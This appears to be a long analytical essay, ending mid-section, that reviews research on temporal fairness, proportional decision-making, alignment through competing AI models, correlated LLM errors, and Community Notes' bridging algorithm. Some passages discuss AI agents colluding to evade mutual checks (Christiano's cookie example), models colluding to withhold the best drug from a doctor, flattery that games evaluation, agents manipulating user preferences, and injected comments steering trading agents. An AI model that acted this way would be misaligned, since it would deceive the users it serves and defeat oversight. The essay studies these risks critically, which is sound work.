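Alamdari and colleagues describe a fairness rule in three parts. A status function records how well each stakeholder has done so far, for example by counting doughnuts. An aggregation function turns these records into one score, and a filter determines when to check. They distinguish four kinds of timing:

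- **long-term:** only the final result counts
- **periodic:** the check comes at regular intervals, such as every month
- **anytime:** the check comes after every step
- **bounded:** the check comes after a particular event, such as every dozen doughnuts

Whether a plan counts as fair can depend on when fairness is checked. Suppose two countries are to receive 80,000 vaccine doses over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then the same to country B. Another sends each country 10,000 every month. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses either way, so a long-term check gives both plans the same result. A monthly check shows that the first plan leaves B 40,000 doses behind A after two months, when people in B may be dying for lack of vaccine.

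The memory doesn't have to hold the whole history. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is sufficient exactly when the status can take only a finite number of values and a machine with a fixed number of internal states could calculate it. A running total kept indefinitely doesn't meet these conditions. In practice, the agent can keep totals over a limited number of decisions, or record only how far each person is ahead of whoever has received the least.

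### Teaching an agent to keep count

Alamdari and colleagues tested whether agents could learn fair behaviour in a simulated doughnut shop. The shop bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps, and each of its five customers is at the counter 80% of the time. If the agent gives a doughnut to an absent customer, the doughnut is wasted. Otherwise, the agent's reward is the sum of ln(1 + doughnuts received so far) over all five customers, a concave function that favours an even distribution.

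Some of the agents stored every customer's total. Others stored only how far each customer was ahead of the least-served one, or reset the totals whenever they were all equal. Another used a recurrent network, which can learn what information to retain, instead of an explicit record.

The researchers' own method, FairQCM, stored the full totals and also learned from hypothetical ones. After each real step, it calculated what the reward would have been if the customers had started with different totals, for up to 32 alternatives. For example, after serving the third customer, the agent could also learn how good that choice would have been if that customer had already received two more doughnuts.

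FairQCM reached the highest fairness score of the learning agents and wasted few doughnuts by the end of training. It did better than an agent with exactly the same memory, so the agents needed both a record of the past and experience of how to act on it.

The second experiment simulated a bank with four loan applicants in two groups. Applicants in one group began with a 50% chance of repaying a loan, and those in the other with a 90% chance. The agent scored best when both groups had received the same number of loans, but it also had to make a profit of at least 10%. All the methods met the profit target, and FairQCM again had the best fairness score.

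Some of FairQCM's advantage may have come from training on much larger batches of experience (2,048 at a time in the doughnut shop, against 64 for the agents with ordinary memories). The results also depend on what the agent counts. In the bank, it could get a perfect fairness score by giving both groups the same number of loans, yet leave the first group worse off. At the starting repayment rates, that group would have five times as many defaults, and each default lowers the applicant's credit score.

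### Making up for the past

A decision that is fair on its own can leave past unfairness uncorrected. Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems*, illustrate this with two lecturers. Over four semesters, one has taught 8.5 courses and the other 3.5. The department now has three more courses to assign. If it splits courses equally from now on, the five-course gap will never close. If it gives all three to the second lecturer, the gap falls to two, and the department can close it the following semester by giving the first lecturer 0.5 courses and the second 2.5.

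An agent that can plan ahead may choose differently. Suppose the first lecturer will be unavailable next semester and the second will have to teach all three courses then. The best choice now is to give the first lecturer 0.5 courses and the second 2.5, which leaves both with a total of nine after two semesters. Giving the second lecturer all three courses now would leave the second with a higher total than the first by the end of next semester.

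Torres and colleagues also let the agent discount the past. If each earlier semester counts for half as much as the one after it, and the department splits all new courses equally, the measured unfairness almost disappears after five semesters. If each counts for 90% as much, the same drop takes 26 semesters. But in both cases the first lecturer has still taught five more courses than the second. A designer who sets the discount is deciding how quickly past unfairness stops counting, and the lecturer who was treated unfairly ought to have a say in that.

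### Turns and proportional shares

*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) applies the same framework to people with different values. It proposes temporal pluralism, in which a system can reflect different stakeholders' values at different times when no single decision would satisfy everyone. Taking turns on Mill Street would be one example.

In their example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has had their preferred kind of food and multiplies the five counts. If each friend has had two suitable dinners, the result is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. If the counts are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, it is 18. The overall score is the product of the results from every check, so if any friend has had no suitable dinners at one check, the score becomes zero and nothing the assistant does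 later can raise it. This protects each friend's first suitable dinner, but after a zero the score can no longer guide the assistant's choices.

Equal turns are less suitable when groups differ in size. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, draw on voting theory for a proportional standard, under which a group with x% of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least x% of the decisions. Suppose 60% of a town always wants one thing and 40% always wants another. Over ten decisions, majority rule gives the majority all ten, while proportionality gives the majority six and the minority four.

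A simple credit system can produce this result. Before each decision, the majority receives 0.6 credits and the minority receives 0.4. Whichever group has more credits gets its way and loses one credit. The majority wins the first, third and fifth decisions, the minority wins the second and fourth, and both balances return to zero. After ten decisions, the majority has won six and the minority four. Anyone can check the credits to see whose turn is next.

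The proportional rule lowers average satisfaction. Under majority rule, every decision satisfies the same 60% of the town. Under the proportional rule, six decisions in ten satisfy that 60% and four satisfy the other 40%, for an average of 52%. But nobody loses every time, which gives the minority a reason to keep accepting the arrangement.

The credit system favours whoever has been losing, whereas Critch and Russell's agent gives more weight to the principal whose predictions came true, however much that principal has already received. Principals who want both could have the agent weight them by their predictions on some decisions and take turns on the rest. They would expect slightly less benefit at the outset, but no one could lose all influence through a run of bad predictions.

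Proportionality is harder to achieve when decisions differ in importance. Winning four decisions about park benches doesn't make up for losing six about schools. Bachmann and colleagues want the system to consider how strongly each decision affects people, but people can exaggerate that, and they can also pretend to dislike a result to save their credits for later. Groups are also rarely as fixed as in the example. Someone in the minority on traffic may be in the majority on schools, so it may be better to keep a record for each person than for each group.

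Bachmann and colleagues propose a framework but do not test it experimentally. Klassen and colleagues leave open which rules people would prefer. They also warn that an agent scored on satisfaction could try to change what people want, since five friends are easier to please if they all like pizza.

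## Competing AI models with different aims

Critch and Russell's robot has several principals. The reverse is more familiar, where one person consults several AI models, each from a company with its own aims. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that this person can sometimes do as well as they would if one model shared their aims exactly, even though none does.

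### A user with several biased advisers

The user, Alice, has to choose an action, and the best choice depends on facts she doesn't fully know. The models have information that would help her. Each provider has a utility function Uᵢ(a, y), which ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on Alice's action a and the state of the world y. Alice has her own utility function, u.

Each provider first commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its model will reply at any point in any conversation. This is like training a model and releasing it in a fixed form. The providers choose their rules simultaneously, knowing how Alice will respond, and each wants her to act in the way it prefers. Alice sees the rules, decides how to question the models, talks to them and acts. Collina and colleagues study the Nash equilibria of this game, which are sets of rules where no provider can gain by changing only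 its own.

Their central condition is that some weighted average of the providers' utilities comes close to Alice's:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The constant c is there because adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change which one is best, and ε is the largest error allowed.

The set of all such averages is called the convex hull. With three providers, it can be pictured as a triangle with one provider's utility at each corner. Alice's utility must lie in or near the triangle, but it can be far from every corner.

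The formula is a weighted sum that nobody in the market has to calculate. The weights must exist, but Alice never learns them, and the providers keep their separate aims.

### Three drug companies

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults medical models sponsored by drug companies. Each model wants the patient to recover but also favours its sponsor's drug. Some hypothetical numbers show how the biases can cancel. Suppose companies X, Y and Z each make one drug, and each model's utility is the benefit to the patient plus a bias:

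| Drug prescribed | Bias of X's model | Bias of Y's model | Bias of Z's model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Y | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Z | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | 0 |

The average of the three utilities is exactly the benefit to the patient, which is all the doctor cares about, so ε is zero.

Now suppose Z withdraws its model but keeps selling its drug. The average bias of the other two models is +0.05 for X, +0.05 for Y and −0.1 for Z. The constant c shifts all three numbers equally, so it can't reduce the 0.15 gap between the highest and lowest, and no other weights make the gap smaller. The best possible ε is therefore half the gap, or 0.075.

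The doctor isn't necessarily worse off yet. A patient might get a benefit of 0.8 from Z's drug and 0.7 from either of the others. If X's model recommends X, the outcome is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to Y's model, but a prescription for Z would be worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Y's model gains by exposing the bad advice, and X's model would likewise expose Y's model for recommending Y.

This protection fails if X and Y agree to split their profits, which gives both models the average of their biases. For the same patient, a prescription for X is then worth 0.75 to both models and one for Z is worth 0.7, so neither gains by mentioning Z. Suppose a third of patients do best on each drug, and the models send half of Z's patients to X and half to Y. Their advice is still right for two-thirds of patients, so a doctor with no other information does best to follow it. If Z's model returned to the market, it would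 gain by giving the doctor accurate advice, and the three biases would again average zero, even if X and Y kept splitting their profits.

Weighting the companies' models differently cannot cancel a bias that all the companies share. For example, if all three companies would rather the doctor prescribe something than recommend exercise, no weighting of their models can represent a doctor without that preference.

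### What the theorems assume

The three main theorems rest on the same argument:

1. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching to the conversation rule that a perfectly aligned model would use.
2. If the switch has the same result whichever provider makes it, the weighted average of the providers' utilities doesn't rise either.
3. That average is within ε of Alice's utility before the switch and after it, leaving aside the constant. Alice's own gain from the switch can therefore be at most 2ε.

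So in every equilibrium, Alice gets at least what a perfectly aligned model would give her, minus 2ε. The theorems use different assumptions to prove the second step.

The first theorem assumes that Alice talks to all the models, and that she could learn exactly which action is best from a perfectly aligned model. Once she knows the best action, it doesn't matter which model she learned it from. The second assumption is easy to satisfy if a model can share all its information, and hard otherwise.

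The second theorem assumes only that an aligned model could teach Alice roughly how good each action is, but she must report her honest estimates in every round and choose by "quantal response", which means picking better actions with higher probability but not always picking the best. Her information and the models' must also be substitutes, meaning roughly that learning one is less useful to someone who already knows the other. Alice then loses 2ε, plus an amount for errors in her estimates and another for her imperfect choices.

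This guarantee is of little use for conversations of realistic length. By the formula, reducing the error in Alice's estimates to 0.01 takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds when there are ten possible actions and a 1% chance of failure. Real conversations may converge much faster, because the formula covers the worst case.

In the third theorem, Alice tests all the models, works out which would serve her best and then uses only that one. She would choose any provider that switched to the aligned rule, so the second step holds automatically and the theorem needs no assumption about information. This setup is also the closest to how a hospital or company might choose a supplier. But Alice has to judge the models accurately during testing, and a model that flatters its users might test well without serving them well.

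All three theorems assume that providers care about what Alice does, whether or not she uses their model. This assumption fits a drug company better than a company that mainly wants subscribers.

#### Why the rivals have to know about each other

Consulting several biased models is not enough. Collina and colleagues show this with the example of a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge gets a utility of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The judge's utility is the sum of the two lawyers' utilities, so the alignment condition holds exactly.

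Suppose each lawyer believes the judge will hear nobody else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge with no information would convict anyway. The defence lawyer says "innocent" whenever the defendant is innocent and half the time when the defendant is guilty. A judge who hears "innocent" then considers guilt and innocence equally likely and, by assumption, acquits in a tie. The judge's average payoff is 5/3, compared with 2 under full information. A prosecutor who knew the defence lawyer's strategy would have a reason to reveal the guilty cases.

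So the benefit depends on the providers responding to one another. If each provider tries to influence users as if it had no rivals, users could still be badly informed, even if the models have the right mixture of biases.

### Testing whether the user is inside the hull

Collina and colleagues tested the alignment condition on three sets of data. The first was 1,000 scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments. GPT-4.1 mini stood in for the human and rated each action from 0 to 100, under an instruction to answer as an ordinary person with common sense. The same model then rated the actions under up to 100 rephrased versions of that instruction, each representing an imperfect attempt at alignment. When all 100 versions were used, the best weighted average of their ratings matched the simulated human's ratings with about 52% less squared error than the best single version.

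The second test again used 100 versions of a prompt, with real people's film ratings from MovieLens as the target. The best weighted average reduced the error by about 71%. A simple average did worse than the best single version, so the weights matter. Results were similar when the researchers built the 100 versions from six characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst for ETHICS, or fans of different film genres for MovieLens.

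The third test, on OpinionQA, compared nine language models' answers to opinion polls with those of individual Americans. On the four survey panels reported in detail, with 50 randomly chosen people in each, the best combination of models with non-negative weights consistently matched a person better than the best single model.

These tests support the idea that a mixture can represent someone better than any of its parts. They are weaker evidence for the condition, because the theorems limit the largest error over all actions and states, whereas the tests measured the average error. A mixture that is close on 990 scenarios and badly wrong on ten would have a low average error and a large ε. Some of the improvement on the polls may also come from hedging, because a person gives one answer, and a mixture that spreads its probability over several answers is never as far off as a model that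 confidently picks the wrong one.

To test the equilibria, the researchers used small tables of utilities, two invented and one from MovieLens, with up to five or six providers. They simulated the version in which Alice picks a single model. The providers took turns changing their rules until none could gain by another change, and a separate search found the equilibrium that was worst for Alice. Even in that equilibrium, she never did worse than the theorem's limit. She often did much better, though in some cases her result was exactly at the limit. In most cases, she gained significantly when a second provider joined the first.

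These simulations included no conversations with language models, so they test the mathematics but provide little evidence about how real companies would behave. The theory also treats Alice as one person with one utility function. Collina and colleagues suggest that the same market might serve many users at once, since each could question the models in their own way, but they leave this for future work.

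### Deliberate misalignment

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) makes a more radical case for diversity. It argues that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible, so people should deliberately maintain AI agents with different objectives so that the agents keep one another in check. The paper calls this approach "managed misalignment". One agent might follow strict moral rules, another maximise good outcomes and a third look for novelty.

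The impossibility argument starts from two results. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop.

*Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution* uses Turing's proof that no general method can determine whether a program will stop to show that none can determine whether an AI agent's answers will settle down. For any program, it is possible to build an agent that runs the program in the background and whose answers settle down if the program stops but keep changing if it doesn't. A general method for telling whether agents settle down would therefore also tell whether programs stop, which Turing proved impossible.

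That much is correct, but it doesn't make misalignment inevitable. Turing's result rules out a method that works for every program, but many individual programs are easy to check. For example, a program that prints "hello" once will clearly stop. Developers only have to understand the agent they are building, and they can choose a design that makes this easier. Present-day language models are hard to check because of their size and the way developers train them, not because of Turing's theorem.

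An agent whose behaviour nobody can predict may also behave well. The proof concerns what people can establish about an agent, while alignment concerns what the agent does. And people can sometimes limit a system without predicting it. If a drug pump has a mechanical limit on the dose, it can't exceed that limit, whatever program controls it. (Few of the harms people fear from advanced AI have such a simple physical limit.)

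The argument also undermines the proposal it is meant to support. According to the supplement, steering an AI is impossible for the same reason that predicting it is. If so, steering a whole ecosystem of AIs by adding contrarian agents should be impossible too. The argument supports only the more modest claim that no test can certify every possible AI. This is a good reason to want a second safeguard in case the first one fails.

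#### Agents that are easy to talk round

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues tested their idea by running ten ethical debates with two groups of models. In the first group, a human expert in AI ethics made provocative arguments to ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok and Meta's LLaMA. The second group consisted of open models, and two of them, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, made the provocative arguments. The debates produced 1,029 comments.

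An "opinion stability index" combined changes in the meaning, emotional tone and complexity of each agent's comments, and a sharp drop in the index counted as a change of opinion. The first group rarely changed opinion and kept to a few topics. The open models changed opinion often, mostly after a provocateur spoke, and covered a wider range of ideas.

The comparison can't show that openness caused the difference, because the groups had different provocateurs as well as different models. The label "proprietary" for the first group is odd, since Meta lets people download LLaMA's weights. The index could drop even if an agent changed its tone but kept its opinion.

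A model that changes its position whenever another agent argues with it adds variety to the discussion, but it isn't much of a check on other agents. The open models also moved towards riskier positions on topics such as euthanasia. The debates didn't test whether a diverse group could stop a harmful agent from acting, which is the protection the proposal is meant to provide.

### When safeguards fail together

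The 2025 preprint *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* claims that the probability of all agents turning harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows, provided their objectives are "orthogonal" (unrelated). If five agents each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all five fail together with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

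Suppose, however, that a shared cause makes all five fail at once 5% of the time. It might be a flaw in data they all trained on, or an attack that works on all of them. The probability that they all fail is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.05001,

or just over 5%. Ten agents, or a thousand, would still leave it at 5%. The two estimates differ by a factor of 5,000, and the only change is the assumption of independence.

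Agents with unrelated objectives can still fail in the same way. An agent that protects forests and another that maximises profits can both believe the same false report. In Project Vend, a manager agent and a shopkeeper agent had opposed duties but ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots.

The exponential claim is useful if any single well-behaved agent can stop all the others. But if a single harmful agent can do serious damage before the rest react, the relevant figure is the probability that at least one agent fails, and adding agents raises it. If each agent independently has a 10% chance of failing, that probability is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, with five agents and 65% with ten.

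### How similar are different models?

The available evidence suggests that models from different companies are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

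Comparing models with random choice can overstate how much they fail together, because people and models alike choose some wrong answers more often than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by estimating how likely other models were to choose each wrong answer. They also measured how different two models' writing was by compressing their texts together, since texts with shared patterns compress better. Among 38 models on ten benchmarks, shared failure beyond chance averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Choosing models whose writing differs more may therefore roughly halve shared failure beyond chance, but doesn't eliminate it.

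The correlation is stronger in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because two excellent forecasters who both give an event a 70% chance will make the same error if it doesn't happen. But human forecasters face the same surprises, so this explains only some of the difference.

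When models make correlated errors, a user gets fewer independent opinions than there are models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of one agent working alone. Different models do better than copies, but their errors are still correlated. In an experiment described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among programs from five models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

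When models make similar judgments, the same people can be rejected everywhere they apply. Kim and colleagues simulated job applicants facing up to 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' rankings had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the same problem for people who apply for loans at several banks, and proposes measuring how often all the models fail the same person instead of each model's errors separately.

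Some of the evidence for similarity is weaker than the rest. An influential paper on the "Artificial Hivemind" argued that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, but it compared these answers with answers to unrelated prompts. As Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, any two replies to the same request will look similar by that standard. They found a smaller effect when they used a stricter comparison, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

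#### Correlation can steady a market or unsettle it

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much diversity can help. Suppose N agents each make errors with variance σ² (a measure of how widely they vary), and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ. The variance of the group's average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks one part of the variance towards zero but leaves the other part unchanged. When seven models made trading decisions in 64 scenarios, the variance was about 0.021 for one model, of which about 0.010 would remain however many models were added. Five models would reduce the variance to about 0.012, and a hundred would reduce it only to 0.010.

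More capable models were more strongly correlated, as Kim and colleagues had also found. Having the same provider made no significant difference, but the seven models gave only 21 pairs, too few to detect a small effect.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market where the true value of an asset jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Replacing random traders with language models, whose judgments were similar and correct, kept the price closer to the true value, and adding more models brought it closer still.

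The result reversed when every agent read the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the average gap between the price and the true value rose to five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower estimate, so some of this effect may come from agents following instructions rather than misjudging the value. Each market contained copies of a single model, so the experiment can't show how much a mixture of models would have helped.

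#### What similarity does to the convex hull

Most of this evidence concerns mistakes about facts, whereas the convex-hull theorems concern differences in aims. A shared mistake doesn't contradict the theorems. A perfectly aligned model with the same false information would give Alice the same bad advice, so she does poorly but no worse than she would with that model.

Shared aims are a more direct threat. If five models overvalue an option by 0.1 to 0.3 relative to the alternatives, every weighted average of them overvalues it by at least 0.1. Adding more models with the same bias doesn't bring the hull closer to Alice.

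Collina and colleagues also consider providers that all try to match Alice's values but make random errors. They prove that a simple average of enough such models will satisfy the condition. With ten actions and ten states, their formula requires about 1,660 models for a 95% chance of keeping ε below 0.05. The proof assumes that the models' errors are independent and average out to zero. If developers train on similar data and reward similar answers, the models may share errors that don't average out.

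### Could the rivals collude?

The theorems cover only what a provider can gain by changing its own rule, not agreements between providers. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects more broadly to safety plans that rely on several AIs. He argues that people who don't know how to do something safely with one AI shouldn't imagine they can do it with two. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replies in the undated essay *On heterogeneous objectives*, where he considers collusion the most principled form of the worry.

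In Christiano's example, two agents can each steal a cookie every day. A successful theft is worth 1 to the thief. If the other agent interferes, the thief loses 2 and the other agent gains 1. Each agent gains from stopping the other, so it seems that no cookie will ever be stolen.

But suppose both agents steal every day and agree that any interference ends the arrangement. Each gains 1 a day. An agent that steals and also stops the other from stealing gains 2 that day and nothing afterwards. Keeping the arrangement is therefore better for any agent that values a reward tomorrow at more than half of the same reward today. Preventing the agents from meeting repeatedly may not prevent this collusion, because they might make binding promises, communicate through signals nobody intended, or predict each other's reasoning.

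Christiano replies that this depends on how developers train the agents. The usual training method makes small changes to a model so that its output scores better in the current situation. It doesn't reward the model for influencing which situations come up later. If stopping a theft scores 1 today, training favours stopping it, even if that ruins an arrangement that would have brought higher scores later. Christiano adds that developers can divide decisions into small pieces, give the agents almost exactly opposed goals, and train them on cases where they would otherwise collude.

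This is a good answer for systems whose parts each do a narrow, immediate task. Christiano doesn't extend it to agents that pursue long-term goals, and expects those to end up serving some combination of their own values. That outcome would resemble the merging of values that some writers expect from advanced AIs. Christiano also warns that training might produce an agent that colludes even though the training process doesn't reward collusion. As developers give models longer tasks and lasting memories, the answer applies to fewer systems. Collina and colleagues note that their assumption of fixed conversation rules may also become less realistic as agents change over time.

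The two arguments are more compatible than they may seem. Christiano thinks combining agents with long-term goals makes sense only if a combination of the agents' values can represent the user's, which is nearly the convex-hull condition. Christiano adds that it would still be hard to know which combination the agents would end up pursuing.

If the condition holds exactly, the providers have little to gain from all conspiring together. With three independent drug companies, the models' utilities always add up to three times the patient's benefit. For the patient who does best on Z's drug, honest advice gives the models of X, Y and Z utilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, a total of 2.4. If they all agree to recommend X's drug instead, they get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, a total of 2.1. X and Y together gain 0.1 while Z loses 0.4, so they couldn't pay Z enough to make up for its loss, assuming money is worth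 the same to all three. More generally, when every provider has a positive weight, no agreement can make all of them better off than fully informing the user would.

Collusion becomes dangerous when the condition fails, because all the providers then want something the user doesn't. Yudkowsky's objection still applies in that case, since a hundred models whose objectives all favor longer conversations, or fewer limits on AI, have no incentive to expose one another. Collina and colleagues ask how to check whether a market meets their condition. A reasonable first step would be to list what the providers have in common.

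## Community Notes: acting only where opposed raters agree

Competing models can protect a user if their biases differ enough to cancel out. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, applies a similar idea to people. If two raters who usually disagree both find a correction helpful, politics is probably not the reason. More than a million people have rated notes since the system began in 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, so it provides evidence from real use on a far larger scale than the experiments with AI agents.

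Contributors write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays successful notes publicly under the post. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) describes the original rule, under which a note needed at least 84% of its raters to find it helpful. Raters tended to approve notes from their own side, so a note could succeed if most of its raters shared its author's politics. On 28 February 2022, the company switched to "bridging", which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree.

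### How the scoring works

The system converts the three possible ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0, then fits a model that predicts each one:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint).

The rater intercept measures how generous a rater is. The note intercept measures how helpful people find the note whatever their viewpoint. The viewpoints are positions on a line with zero in the middle. If a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the product of their positions is positive and raises the prediction. If they are on opposite sides, the product is negative and lowers the prediction.

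The system calculates raters' positions from their ratings alone, placing raters close together if they judge the same notes alike. It uses no political labels, but the results match politics well. On posts by Republican members of the US Congress, 95% of the notes fall on one side of zero, and 95% of those on posts by Democrats fall on the other, according to *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025).

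The core rule that X published shows a note if its own intercept is at least 0.40. Take two invented notes, with the overall mean and the rater intercepts set to zero:

| | Note intercept | Note viewpoint | Prediction for a rater at +0.7 | Prediction for a rater at −0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note P | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Note Q | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.76 | −0.36 |

X shows P and withholds Q, although the first rater likes Q more than P. A prediction below zero is off the rating scale and means a firm rejection. If four-fifths of the raters were at +0.7, Q would have an average rating of 0.54 and P 0.49, so a ranking by average would put Q first. The intercepts would stay the same if the model had enough ratings from both sides to estimate them.

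Fitting the model also discourages high note intercepts. It penalizes large values, and *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) weights the penalty at 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for viewpoints, to match X's code. So if shared politics can explain why people liked a note, the model attributes their ratings mostly to politics.

X has since added other conditions. A note's viewpoint must be within 0.5 of zero, a test Q would also fail. X also sets minimum numbers of helpful ratings and uses separate models for particular topics and groups of users. Notes that qualify wait at least 30 minutes before they appear, and up to 180 if they seem likely to lose their status, according to X's documentation from March 2025.

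The disagreement therefore stays in the model as a set of viewpoints that readers never see, so a post on X with fifty disputed notes looks the same as one that nobody has questioned. An assistant built for Overton pluralism would instead describe both sides.

### Most notes never appear

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed all 1.9 million notes written up to March 2025. Of the notes that called a post misleading, X showed 11.97%, rated 2.81% unhelpful and left the other 85.22% without a verdict. The share shown has hardly changed since. In June 2026, Andreou and Sirivianos put it at 10.85% of the 2.3 million notes with at least five ratings.

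Disagreement between raters is only part of the reason notes stay undecided. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a note effectively needs ten ratings to appear, and that 54% of the undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer. Those notes had too few ratings to appear, whether or not opposed raters agreed on them. A shortage of ratings also explains why X showed only 7.76% of notes in Greek. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings per note, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%, slightly above the global one.

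Successful notes also arrive late. In early 2025, half of them appeared more than 15 hours and 17 minutes after the original post. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes at X's parent company, SpaceXAI, cite a study by Slaughter and colleagues in which reposts fell by 46% once a note was attached. But Bertani and colleagues put the half-life of reposts on X at about six hours. If reposts tail off at that rate, 17% of them are still to come after 15 hours and 17 minutes, and cutting those by 46% would prevent about 8% of the total. A note that appeared after two hours would prevent about 37%. According to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), X began testing a new way of combining scores in November 2025 in response to complaints about speed.

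### Elections, and a false claim about 24,000 votes

X shows a smaller share of notes on contested subjects than of other notes. During the 2024 US presidential election, it showed 6.9% of notes about the election, compared with 14.7% of all notes from the same weeks. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found smaller gaps in the same direction in Britain, France and Germany. X showed 39% of notes about scams and impersonation.

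A case from June 2026 makes it harder to believe that these averages only reflect worse notes about elections. While Los Angeles was counting votes for mayor, the Associated Press's automated feed updated the totals for one group of candidates 60 seconds before another. Somebody took a screenshot in between, and posts spread the claim that the conservative challenger, Spencer Pratt, had received none of 24,000 new votes. In fact, Pratt had received 21,870 across the two updates, more than either main rival.

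DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts making this claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly debunked the claim, many citing the county's own results. X showed none of them. Nearly all had plenty of ratings, so this time the bridging rule itself blocked them. DiResta concludes that disagreement along party lines can block notes that state a basic fact.

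The rule may also miss some agreement. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings with two viewpoints per person instead of one, and its predictions improved. The first viewpoint was left against right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions, though they didn't measure trust directly. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically, X showed 71.5% of those that also united people on the second viewpoint, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most on it. It isn't obvious that X should show more of these notes. Requiring agreement on both viewpoints would be stricter than the present rule, while accepting agreement on either would be looser.

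### What the rule did to the raters

Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before the switch to bridging with the seven months after it, using data on 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. After the switch, contributors' estimated viewpoints were less sharply divided into two camps. Their ratings of one another also split them less neatly into two opposing groups, with the score for this split falling from 0.74 to 0.65. However, the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%.

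That result is encouraging for a system meant to operate despite disagreement, and it also held among contributors who were active in both periods. But the number of contributors was growing at the time, and no comparison group kept the old rule. In a sample of 160 notes, ten independent evaluators gave higher average scores to notes from after the switch (28.8 versus 15.5), but the difference could be due to chance.

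The division may look milder partly because raters are conforming. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) explains that a contributor's "rating impact" rises when their rating matches the note's final status and falls when it doesn't. Newcomers need enough rating impact before they can write notes. Another filter removes raters who diverge systematically from the consensus. Both rules give people a reason to predict the outcome instead of saying what they think. If they do, the model loses the honest disagreement it needs to tell P from Q.

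### Blocking a note is easier than publishing one

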